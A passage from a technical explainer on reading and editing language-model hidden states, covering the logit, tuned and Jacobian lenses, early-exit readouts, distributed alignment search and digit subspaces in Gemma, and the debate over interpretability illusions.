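F contains nearly the whole hidden state, so models probably need it. In a single pass, Guda shuffled F's coordinates and flipped some of their signs one eighth of the way through the models. This changed the next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.85 nats. Rotating D at the same layer changed them by only 0.05 nats, partly because later layers corrected the change. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, the rotation turned D by about 100°, but by the second-to-last layer D was within 2° of its original direction.

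Halving F instead of shuffling it also had a small effect, 0.05 nats. Guda takes this to mean that F works through its direction and not its length. The architecture makes a small effect likely, because halving F nearly halves the whole state, and every later module normalizes its input before using it. Halving still has some effect, because each module's output is then larger relative to the shortened state it is added to.

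The clearest evidence that the remainder matters comes from a different replacement, in which Guda used the previous token's F component at each step but kept the current P, D and S. In all ten models, every continuation had diverged from the original by the second generated token. Rotating only the directions along which F changes from token to token, 64 of them in most models, made 92 percent of the continuations incoherent. Once D and S are removed, there is too little variation between prompts along these directions for them to stand out in an analysis of the prompts, but the later layers depend on them to track the current position in the text.

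## Reading the answer before the last layer

The depth claim, that earlier layers carry the answer along the same direction as the last layer, is false in general. If it were true, we could follow the answer from layer to layer by taking the dot product of each hidden state with the readout direction. The heads that steer GPT-2 small's Name Movers are evidence against it. A short calculation shows why it fails and which direction to use at an earlier layer.

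### The direction changes with the layer and the prompt

Let h_ℓ be the hidden state after layer ℓ at the last position of the prompt. The remaining layers turn it into the last hidden state, h_L. If we add a small vector δ to h_ℓ, each entry of h_L changes, to a first approximation, by a weighted sum of the entries of δ. The table of these weights is the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of h_L changes when we change entry j of h_ℓ. So

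change in h_L ≈ J δ

and taking the dot product with the readout direction v gives

change in v · h_L ≈ v · (J δ) = (Jᵀ v) · δ

Here Jᵀ is the transpose of J, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Both expressions on the right are the sum of vᵢ Jᵢⱼ δⱼ over all i and j. At layer ℓ, the direction that moves v · h_L most for a step of a given length is therefore Jᵀv. (To move the margin itself, which the final normalization divides by the state's scale, one first removes from v its component along h_L. At a tie this component is zero.)

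Later layers add to the residual stream, so J is the identity matrix plus a matrix J_U, which describes how their additions respond to a change in h_ℓ. This gives

Jᵀ v = v + J_Uᵀ v

The first term is the effect that passes straight through the residual stream, and the second is the effect of the change on what later layers write. After the last layer the second term is zero, so the direction is v. At an earlier layer the direction is still v if a small change in h_ℓ doesn't alter how much the later layers write along v, and it points the same way as v if the second term only lengthens or shortens it. Otherwise the direction depends on the layer. It also depends on the prompt, because attention and MLPs are nonlinear, so their response to a small change varies with their input.

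Before its last layer, the earlier toy model had the states (1.5, 1.5, −1) for France and (1.5, 1.5, 1) for Italy, with v = (0.5, −0.5, 0). The last layer multiplied v by minus the third coordinate and added the result to the state. Raising the third coordinate by 1 therefore lowers v · h_L by |v|², which is 0.5, so Jᵀv is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Its dot products with the two states are 0.5 and −0.5, the correct margins before normalization, while the dot product of v with each state is zero. If the layer also removes its input's component along v, the right direction becomes (0, 0, −0.5), which is orthogonal to v.

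Now suppose that some prompts begin with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The last layer's attention module detects this instruction and makes the layer add v times the third coordinate, without the minus sign. The direction for these prompts is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Because the information about the instruction is at another position, the state at the last position is the same as before, and nobody could tell from it alone which answer the model will give.

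### Three ways to read an intermediate state

A "lens" is a method that turns an intermediate hidden state into a score for every token. The three best-known lenses all end with the model's final normalization and unembedding, but differ in what they do to the state first.

| Lens | Scores | Where the matrix comes from | Direction for a pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U · norm(h_ℓ) | No matrix | v |
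| Tuned lens | W_U · norm(A h_ℓ + b) | Training to match the model's final predictions | Aᵀv, with a cutoff that depends on b |
| Jacobian lens | W_U · norm(J̄ h_ℓ) | Averaging the Jacobian over many texts | J̄ᵀv |

A and J̄ differ between layers but stay the same for every prompt. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can therefore correct for a direction that changes with depth, but not for one that changes with the prompt.

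The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It needs no training data, and it in effect assumes that the depth claim is true. For a pair of tokens, it gives the sum of the attribution scores of all the components that have written to the state so far, but on a different scale. It leaves out what later layers will write, even if their inputs already determine it.

For this reason the logit lens works best near the end of the network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to infer "Mars", which the prompt didn't mention. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but before 58 percent of the model's depth its top tokens were fragments such as "vah"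 and "valea". With some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the logit lens doesn't yield plausible predictions.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. They kept the model fixed and, for each layer, trained a matrix A and an offset b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the toy model, this training could find the direction (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) from examples.

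Like any other probe, the tuned lens could also find directions that the model doesn't use but that predict the answer just as well. Suppose that prompts about France are often in French, and that one coordinate of the hidden state records the language. Training the lens would give this coordinate some weight for "Paris", even if no later layer used it to choose the capital.

In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the other two lenses at every depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, its matrix had almost no effect. When they removed its offset, its predictions there became nearly the same as those of the logit lens, which were close to useless. The offset is the same for every prompt, so most of the advantage in these layers came from raising the probability of tokens that are likely in general. On the prompt about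 Mars, the tuned lens put "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the model onward and ranked "Mars" lower.

### How much a fitted map recovers

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured the difference between raw and fitted readouts at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 24 layers. Kaplan was studying early exit, which saves computation by taking a token from an intermediate layer whenever the readout there is confident enough.

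Kaplan's measure, acceptance, is the share of positions at which the readout's top token is one that the full model might plausibly have sampled. A token counts as plausible if it is among the full model's most probable tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to 90 percent. If the full model gives one token at least 90 percent probability, the readout's top token must match it exactly, but more tokens are acceptable when the probability is spread more widely.

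| Treatment of the state before the unembedding | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003–0.014 |
| Rotation | 0.05–0.10 |
| Rotation and one scale factor | 0.35–0.47 |
| Fitted matrix and offset | 0.61–0.78 |

The ranges cover different kinds of text. Kaplan calculated the rotation that best aligned the states at layer 12 with the final ones. Training started with the matrix as the identity and the offset as zero, then adjusted both to reproduce the token that the full model had chosen at each position of its own responses. The training data had about 21,000 positions from explanatory prose, Python code and lists of facts extracted from short passages. The test data had about 5,400 positions from other responses.

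Halfway through this model's layers, the original readout rows recover an acceptable token from the untreated state for only about 1 position in 100, which is strong evidence against the depth claim in this model. A fixed linear map can recover one for most positions. The fitted matrix left the length of a typical vector almost unchanged but shrank a minority of directions by a factor of up to fifty. So the middle layers seem to be hard to read partly because of a few directions that the map has to suppress.

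The jump from adding a scale factor is puzzling. Kaplan explains that intermediate states are shorter than final ones, and that the fitted factor of 10.4 corrects for this. But acceptance depends only on the top token, and rescaling the whole state doesn't change which token that is, with or without the final normalization. The factor can matter only if the calculation also adds an offset that the factor doesn't multiply. If the offset were the average final state, for example, the factor would determine how much the prompt's own state counts relative to that average. Kaplan's description of this variant doesn't mention an offset. Until someone clarifies this, the figures of 0.35 to 0.47 don't show that length is the main difference between the layers.

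Kaplan also added a small neural network with one hidden layer to the fitted matrix. This tripled the number of parameters but raised acceptance over all the test positions only from 0.638 to 0.645. Kaplan concludes that the limit is the information available at that depth, not the readout's flexibility. That may be right, but the network was 95 percent accurate on its training positions, so it had mostly memorized them, and more training data might have helped it. The readout also uses only one position, while the layers it replaces can still bring in information from earlier positions, as in the toy example with the instruction to answer wrongly.

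A map that works on one kind of text can fail on another. A matrix trained only on prose had an acceptance of 0.66 on prose and 0.17 on Python code. One trained on all three kinds of text reached 0.64 and 0.61, close to the separate matrices trained for each. A single linear map can therefore serve several kinds of text, but training on prose alone didn't find it. (The study is a single-author preprint, and Kaplan carried out the experiments with the help of Claude models.)

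### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which states tend to come before which predictions. Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens based instead on what the later layers do with a state. They measured how a small change to the state at position t would affect the final hidden state at that position and at every later one, and averaged the results:

J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

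The texts were 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, similar to the model's pretraining data. With only ten sequences, the lens still beat the other two on the tests described below. For Sonnet 4.5, the team stopped one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

Multiplying a token's readout row by the averaged matrix gives the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, even with the averaging, this vector is exactly the direction in which a small step raises the token's score most on average across contexts. This holds when the row includes the final normalization's gain and the division by the scale is ignored.

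Averaging can hide effects that cancel. If half the toy model's prompts ask for the wrong answer, we average (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and get (0.5, −0.5, 0), which is v again. The Jacobian lens would then give a tie for France and for Italy, although the third coordinate affects the answer on every prompt.

Because the Jacobian lens includes later positions, a high-scoring word is one that the current state tends to make the model write now or at some later point. In most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want to find the steps that lead to an answer rather than the answer itself.

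To compare the lenses on that task, they wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked this word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and large on the others, which included multilingual prompts, arithmetic and planned rhymes in couplets. On the two-step questions, removing a state's component along the J-lens vector for the unstated word changed the output about twice as much as doing the same with either of the other lenses' vectors. The team still calls the logit lens very useful in practice, since it finds much of the same content in later layers.

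### What J-space is

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of vectors you can build from a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Without these restrictions, J-space would usually include every possible hidden state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, and we would learn nothing from finding that a state belongs to it.

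Suppose the J-lens vectors in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If we allow only one at a time, J-space consists of three rays from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to it, but their sum (1, 1) does not, so J-space isn't a linear subspace. If we allow two at a time, the wedges between the rays fill the whole plane. In a model with thousands of dimensions, allowing 25 at a time leaves most of the space uncovered.

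This makes J-space different from the readout subspace for a set of answers, which is the same for every state. To find a state's J-space component, one searches for the few J-lens vectors that best reproduce the state, and these can differ between states. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 vectors typically contributed more than random vectors would have. Together they accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance of the hidden states, beyond what random vectors could explain.

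### Swapping words in the middle layers

In the main intervention, the researchers express part of the hidden state as a combination of the J-lens vectors for a source word and a target word, then swap the two coefficients and leave everything orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the middle layers, the answer changed to "6".

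On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate word 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer. This counts against the objection that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

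In another experiment, replacing "France" with "China" at a middle layer changed the capital, language and continent that the model named to those that fit China. The same edit therefore moves the margin between "Paris" and "Beijing" after one prompt and the margin between "French" and "Chinese" after another. The Jacobian formula predicts this dependence on the prompt. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were most common where the source word had a weak presence in the J-lens before the swap.

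To test whether the rest of the hidden state holds the same information, the researchers averaged hidden states over different prompts that implied the same intermediate word. This gave them a vector for that word without using the lens. They then split the vector into a J-space component, which held about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the relevant J-lens coordinates in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent.

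The method somewhat favors the J-space component, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions with a large average effect on what the model writes. But that definition concerns how the "spider" vector affects writing the word "spider". It doesn't guarantee that replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector will make the model count six legs.

The lens can also show a word that the model isn't using for its current task. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages and swapped the name of each passage's language, for example Spanish for French. When asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it, the model gave an answer that matched the swapped language almost every time. But when asked to continue a Spanish passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in both kinds of task.

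A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, although number words were almost absent from the readout. Number words did appear when the model was asked how many characters were in a line. On this evidence, a word's absence from a J-lens readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information, and a word that does appear may have no effect on the next token.

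Gurnee and colleagues list further limits. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and a list of words doesn't show how they relate to each other. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, including almost all of those from roughly the first third of the layers. The team can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what they contain. Most of the results come from Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public, although the team has released code for using the lens on open models.

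### What averaging selects

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) question whether an averaged Jacobian describes what happens on any particular prompt. A Jacobian is accurate only near the state where it is calculated, and an average of many can be unlike all of them. In four open models, they found that the singular values of the average Jacobian could differ substantially from those of individual Jacobians.

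They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. Take a direction u of length 1 and look at the change that a small step along it makes to the final state. The length of the averaged change is

|J̄ u| = growth × lag coherence × context coherence

Growth is the average length of the change over all contexts and later positions. Lag coherence is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within a text, and context coherence is the fraction of this that remains after averaging over texts as well. Both lie between 0 and 1. If a step produces a change of length 2 in every text, but in opposite directions in two equally common kinds of text, growth is 2, context coherence is 0, and the lens shows nothing. (Their formula starts from the position after the current one, while Gurnee and colleagues also include the current position.)

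The lens should therefore favor content whose effect is strong, lasts over many tokens and is similar across texts, such as the topic of a document. It should be poor at showing content that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, or whose effect depends on context. These factors don't depend on how much the states vary along a direction, which fits with J-space accounting for so little of the variance.

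Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory by training two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables and adjusting one of the factors at a time. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order with few exceptions, though the results for context coherence were noisier. The researchers acknowledge that these are toy models with easy tasks. Their theory doesn't contradict the swap experiments, which measure the effect of J-lens vectors directly, but it does mean that a word could be missing from a readout because of the averaging.

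*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) interprets the lens more favorably, as an approximate linear fit to the average of the final hidden states at the current and later positions. It attributes the lens's failure in early layers to the error of this approximation. The argument draws on a 1981 result by the statistician Charles Stein. Ostrow and colleagues object to this kind of argument because the version of Stein's result it needs assumes normally distributed states, and hidden states in transformers have a few extremely large entries. If they are right, the averaged Jacobian may not be close to the best linear fit.

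### Has the model settled on an answer?

The model's probabilities for the next token are a fixed function of the prompt. In that sense they are determined before the first layer runs, and a reader powerful enough to imitate all the layers could predict them from the embeddings. A more flexible reader can therefore succeed at an earlier layer because it does more of the remaining computation itself. So a lens that shows "red" a third of the way through the model does not by itself show that the model has already computed that answer.

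A more useful test is whether the later layers still depend on the steps that lead to the answer. If changing "Mars" to another planet at a given layer would still change the color, the answer isn't fixed by that layer, even if a lens gives "red" a high probability. By this standard, the tuned lens seems to predict "red" before the answer is fixed. Gurnee and colleagues didn't report this swap for the Mars prompt, but on other two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word in the middle layers often changed the answer.

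Arithmetic gives a clearer example. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top result in the J-lens readout for Opus 4.5 was 21 about 71 percent of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching pointed to the same depths. So halfway through, the model probably still had several steps of the calculation left.

In Kaplan's study, fitted readouts halfway up Qwen2.5-7B had an acceptance of 0.87 on arithmetic word problems, the highest of the seven kinds of text tested. The model solved all 60 test problems when run in full, but only 12 when the system took a token from the middle layer wherever the readout gave it a probability above 0.7. One response began with a plausible sentence about how to find a car's mileage, then gave "Miles: 1000", a number that was not in the problem. Kaplan estimates that only about five of the roughly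 200 tokens in a response carry the answer, so a readout can get most tokens right and still get those few wrong.

Some failures may have causes other than a wrong digit at the middle layer. An early mistake also changes the model's later input, and the system has to approximate the values for the layers it skipped. But the results are consistent with a readout that predicts stock phrases well and the results of unfinished calculations poorly.

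A forecast of the answer can still be useful for saving computation, or for estimating an answer while a model is still reasoning. For these uses, a readout doesn't have to rely on the same information as the later layers, as long as its correlations hold on new text. The logit lens relies on fewer correlations because it isn't trained, but it doesn't prove that an answer is final either. A large margin for "Paris" at a middle layer means that earlier components have written something along the readout direction, which a later layer may still erase.

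## Changing the answer by editing a few directions

After the last layer, researchers can use the readout rows to calculate which direction to edit to change an answer. At earlier layers, no formula gives one direction for every prompt, so many researchers use an optimizer to search for directions that change the answer. These searches often succeed with very few directions, but researchers disagree about what that success proves.

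### Swapping part of a hidden state

Suppose we want to replace only part of one prompt's hidden state with the same part of another's. We choose k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and make them the columns of a matrix R. The product Rᵀh then lists the state's projections on the k directions. If h_b is the state of the base prompt, whose answer we want to change, and h_d is the state of the donor prompt, the edited state is

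h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_d − h_b)

The base state now has the donor's k projections, and everything at right angles to the k directions stays as it was.

In the earlier toy model, the state after the last layer is (2, 1, −1) for France and (1, 2, 1) for Italy. Let R have one column, (0.71, −0.71, 0), which is the readout direction scaled to length 1. The states' projections onto it are 0.71 and −0.71, and swapping them turns the state for France into (1, 2, −1). The model now answers "Rome", although the third coordinate still comes from the prompt about France. Swapping only the third coordinate would give (2, 1, 1) and leave the answer at "Paris".

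The effects of the two swaps are reversed one layer earlier, where the states are (1.5, 1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1.5, 1). These differ only in the third coordinate, so swapping that coordinate changes the answer and swapping along the readout direction changes nothing.

In a real model we don't know the right R in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning it. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed. For each pair of prompts, it makes the swap with the current R, runs the remaining layers, and computes the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer the swap should produce. It then adjusts R to lower this number, while keeping R's columns at right angles to each other.

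Researchers score the result on new pairs by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every swap has the same effect in the network as in the simple algorithm the researchers propose. The method doesn't determine k, so researchers usually try several values, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number of dimensions along with the directions.

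### Two-digit answers in Gemma 4

Arithmetic is a good test of how such directions relate to the readout, because we know which tokens the model chooses between. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, which has 48 layers and 3,840-dimensional hidden states. They gave it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as an image, and told it to output only the number. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so "52" takes two tokens.

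The team edited the state after layer 43 at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes its first digit. They learned a separate subspace for each of the four kinds of problem (addition or subtraction, text or image), starting from random directions within the part of the space where the states vary most. They tried 16, 22 and 32 directions and chose 22, the smallest number that kept at least 90 percent of the 32-direction score in all four cases. When they swapped the state along these 22 directions, the model wrote the donor's complete number 69 to 86 percent of the time.

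The figure of 22 depends on that threshold and on the values the team tried, so we shouldn't read it as the exact number of dimensions Gemma uses. Still, it is well above nine, the most dimensions the readout subspace of ten digits can have. To see what the additional directions do, the researchers took the differences between the digits' readout rows and rotated the 22 directions within their own subspace so that all the overlap with those differences fell on nine of them, which I will call coupled. The other 13, which I will call uncoupled, are at right angles to every difference between digit rows.

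On average, only about a quarter of the nine coupled directions' squared length lies in the digits' readout subspace, so being coupled doesn't make them readout directions. The digit differences account for about 10 to 11 percent of the squared length of the whole 22-dimensional basis, and all of that overlap belongs to the nine coupled directions.

The swaps depend heavily on that quarter. When the team removed the digits' readout subspace from the learned subspace and repeated the swaps, the share of complete donor answers fell from 0.826 to 0.008 on text addition and to 0.005 or less on the other three kinds of problem. Removing nine random directions instead left the share at 0.634 on text addition and between 0.339 and 0.791 on the others.

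The score counts only complete numbers, so an edit that can no longer change the first digit usually fails even if it carries the right second digit. The score is therefore not enough to conclude that all of the model's information about its answer lies in the readout subspace.

### Changing the second digit

Juan and colleagues therefore tested the two digits separately. When the donor's first digit differed from the base's, swapping only the nine coupled directions gave the donor's first digit a probability of 94.7 percent. Swapping only the 13 uncoupled directions gave it a probability of 14.0 percent.

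They then combined two donors. For example, the base problem might be 17 + 14, with the coupled part of the state taken from a problem whose answer is 52 and the uncoupled part from one whose answer is 57. Both answers begin with 5, the digit the model is about to write, and differ only in the second digit. The model wrote the second donor's answer (57 in this example) in 69.2 percent of cases and the first donor's in 3.7 percent. When both parts came from the first donor, it wrote that donor's answer 79.9 percent of the time. The probability of the shared first digit was nearly the same in both conditions, 0.963 and 0.965.

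In a further test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit themselves and looked at the probabilities for the second, without editing anything at the new position:

| Coupled part | Uncoupled part | Probability of "2" | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 52 | From 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| From 52 | From 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| From 52 | Base, unedited | 0.132 | 0.087 |

The numbers 52 and 57 stand for many such pairs. With the mixed state, the second donor's digit was the model's top choice in 77.6 percent of 1,536 cases. When the uncoupled part came from a third number with the same first digit, the probability of the second donor's digit rose only to 0.020, so the effect depends on which number supplies the uncoupled part.

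The edit reaches the second digit through attention. At each position and layer, the model stores vectors that attention modules at later positions will read. An edit made after layer 43 can only affect the vectors stored in later layers. At the next position, Juan and colleagues measured the edit's effect along the digits' readout directions after each layer and compared it with the natural difference between a prompt with the answer 57 and one with the answer 52. The cosine similarity was 0.11 after layer 44 and 0.72 after layer 45, and its median in the final layer was 0.85. So later layers turn a change at right angles to the digits' readout directions at one position into a difference along those directions at the next.

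Combining parts from two different donors can produce a number that neither donor had. With a coupled part from 52 and an uncoupled part from 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6 percent of cases. On the same kind of pairs, taking everything from one donor produced that donor's number in 74.5 percent of cases.

### What is left of the storage claim

The storage claim is false for Gemma at layer 43 if "the answer" means the whole number. The model stores information about the second digit in directions orthogonal to every difference between the digits' readout rows, and changing those directions changes the second digit.

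There is also evidence against the claim for the first digit alone. Juan and colleagues averaged the states of all problems with the same result, kept only the uncoupled part, and aligned these averages across the four kinds of problem. They could then pick out the right number from 20 not used for the alignment 75.5 percent of the time. Knowing only the last digits would give about half right at best, because most last digits occur about twice among 20 numbers. The uncoupled part must therefore also hold some information about the first digit. In the terms used earlier, this information is available but barely expressed, since swapping the uncoupled part has little effect on the first digit the model writes.

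The pattern also extends beyond the 13 directions. Random 13-dimensional subspaces at right angles to the digit rows still gave 38.3 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent by chance. States from prompts that require no calculation, such as "Repeat this number: 43 =", had much the same arrangement in the uncoupled subspace. This subspace therefore seems to hold the number the model is about to write, whether calculated or copied.

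The team defined the readout subspace from the unembedding rows and didn't mention the final normalization's gain. Unless their software had already multiplied the gain into the rows, the 13 directions are only approximately at right angles to the true readout directions, which makes the split inexact. The error is probably small, because replacing the uncoupled part barely changed the first digit's probability.

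No attention module follows the last layer, so information about the second digit has to leave the position earlier. This is one reason to expect the storage claim to fail below the last layer.

The same experiments bear on the depth claim. Gemma uses the same readout rows for the digits whether a problem is given as text or as an image, but the learned subspaces differ. For the same operation, using a text subspace on image problems, or the reverse, recovered only 53.2 percent of the effect of the subspace learned for the problem's own format. Fitting one rotation and one scale factor between the two subspaces raised this to 91.4 percent, while a random rotation recovered almost nothing. At layer 43, then, Gemma represents changes from one number to another in a similar arrangement for both formats, but along partly different directions.

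A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern, but editing its directions controlled the answer less reliably. The experiment used 32 directions at layer 37 of 40, nine coupled and 23 uncoupled. Swapping all of them produced the donor's complete number only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Exchanging the uncoupled part raised the rate at which the model chose the second donor's digit from 5.3 to 38.9 percent, while the probability of the shared first digit barely changed (0.979 to 0.971). An uncoupled part from an unrelated number with the same first digit had no such effect. The full swap's low success rate means that the 32 directions miss much of what determines Ministral's answer, but the split between the current digit and the next one doesn't seem unique to Gemma.

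These results are for sums and differences below 100. For multiplication in Gemma, the researchers found that control over the answer was weaker and spread over more layers, and they left multiplication out of the main experiments.

### Four directions or fewer

Controlling other choices takes far fewer directions. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied sentences in which one object has different colors in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. There were four possible colors. To control which context's color the model would give, they swapped part of the hidden state at the word for the object.

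They first tried the simplest hand-built direction, the average state for one context minus the average state for the other. Adding it to the state in Qwen2.5-3B changed the color in 48 percent of cases. Twenty random directions of the same length did so in 16 to 58 percent of cases, with an average of 40, so the hand-built direction was no better than chance. At one layer, three random directions changed the color in anywhere from 2 to 57 percent of cases, so comparing the hand-built direction with only one of them could have made it look very good or useless.

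Swapping gave a clearer result. The table shows how often the model switched to the painting's color on test items after an edit at layer 34 of 36:

| Part of the state swapped | Switched |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference of averages | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, one learned direction was enough for 100 percent, against 58 and 70 percent for the single-direction baselines.

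The baseline of 58 percent is strange, because a random direction in a space of about 2,000 dimensions picks up so little of the difference between two states that swapping along it should rarely change an answer. Steele and colleagues explain the baseline as leakage, meaning that a swap along any direction lets some of the painting's color through. Perhaps the model would have favored the painting's color on many of these items even without the swap. They count only the margin above the baseline as evidence, which is right under either explanation.

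A learned direction can succeed where the difference of averages fails because DAS selects directions by their effect on the output. The difference of averages shows where two groups of states differ, whether or not later layers respond to that difference. Numbers in language models often form circular patterns, with the last digit going round like the hours on a clock. Similarly, the 11 learned directions that best matched these patterns in the Gemma study recovered only 23 percent of the full effect. The other 11 recovered 7 percent, and the full effect needed both groups. In Llama 3.1-8B, the 11 best-matching directions recovered 84 percent.

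Steele and colleagues interpret their subspace as a general switch that selects which context the model reads from. As evidence, they show that directions learned on one type of context also work on others, such as beliefs, hypotheticals and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the original type, this transfer scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in the three models.

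The subspace may consist mostly of the colors' readout directions, which would be a simpler explanation for part of this result. Four colors have a readout subspace of at most three dimensions, and layer 34 is close to the end of Qwen. The readout directions would also transfer between contexts, because the answer is always one of the same four words. This explanation works less well for Pythia, where a single direction was enough at layer 19 of 32.

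In another experiment, they gave Qwen a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. Editing the directions learned for the color changed the reported color every time but never the recipient, so the model named a new color while still applying the rule to the old one. Editing the directions learned for the recipient changed the recipient every time, and also changed the reported color in 32 percent of cases. In Falcon3, however, the color edit also changed the recipient in 49 percent of cases.

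### An edit that bypasses the model's own route

An optimizer that scores R only by the final answer may settle on directions that the model doesn't normally use to produce it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
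| 2 | always 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

The output is 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x, and only unit 3 contributes to it. With input 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and with input 5 it is (5, 0, 5). If we replace unit 3's value in the first state with its value in the second, the first state becomes (1, 0, 5) and the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should.

We can instead swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve unit 3. Replacing the original projection, 0.71, with the donor's, 3.54, adds (2, 2, 0) to the state and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's value. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction gets a perfect score, even though the unit that normally carries the value hasn't changed.

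Unit 1 differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. Unit 2 would affect the output but never varies, so they call its direction dormant. Editing along a direction halfway between the two uses the difference in unit 1 to change unit 2.

MLP layers in a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 inner neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the inner activations don't affect the output. On the John-and-Mary task, DAS found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. The researchers also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments supported it. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone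 to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of the learned direction that the next weights map to zero, then checking whether the edit still works. The reply applies this test to unit 3 in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 · (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. An edit with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the one direction that both sides consider genuine.

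The objection is sound, but it depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Without rescaling, the same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the test ranks it above the genuine one. With rescaling, which the original code did according to the reply, both directions give 5 and the test accepts both. (A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but by this arithmetic it disappears.) In either case, the test doesn't show which direction is genuine in this network.

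Wu and colleagues' stronger point is that editing the directions in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of the unedited prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the shift in the margin. A score this low would normally lead researchers to conclude that they had found nothing, so in 2024 there was little evidence that the problem produces convincing false discoveries in practice.

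### Edits that pass with high scores

Stronger, more recent evidence comes from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which trained an edit on a relation that no competent English model should have. It paired male subjects, such as "The man next to the counter", with singular verbs and female subjects with plural ones. If swapping the subject's gender can switch the model from "is" to "are", the edit can't be revealing a rule the model already had.

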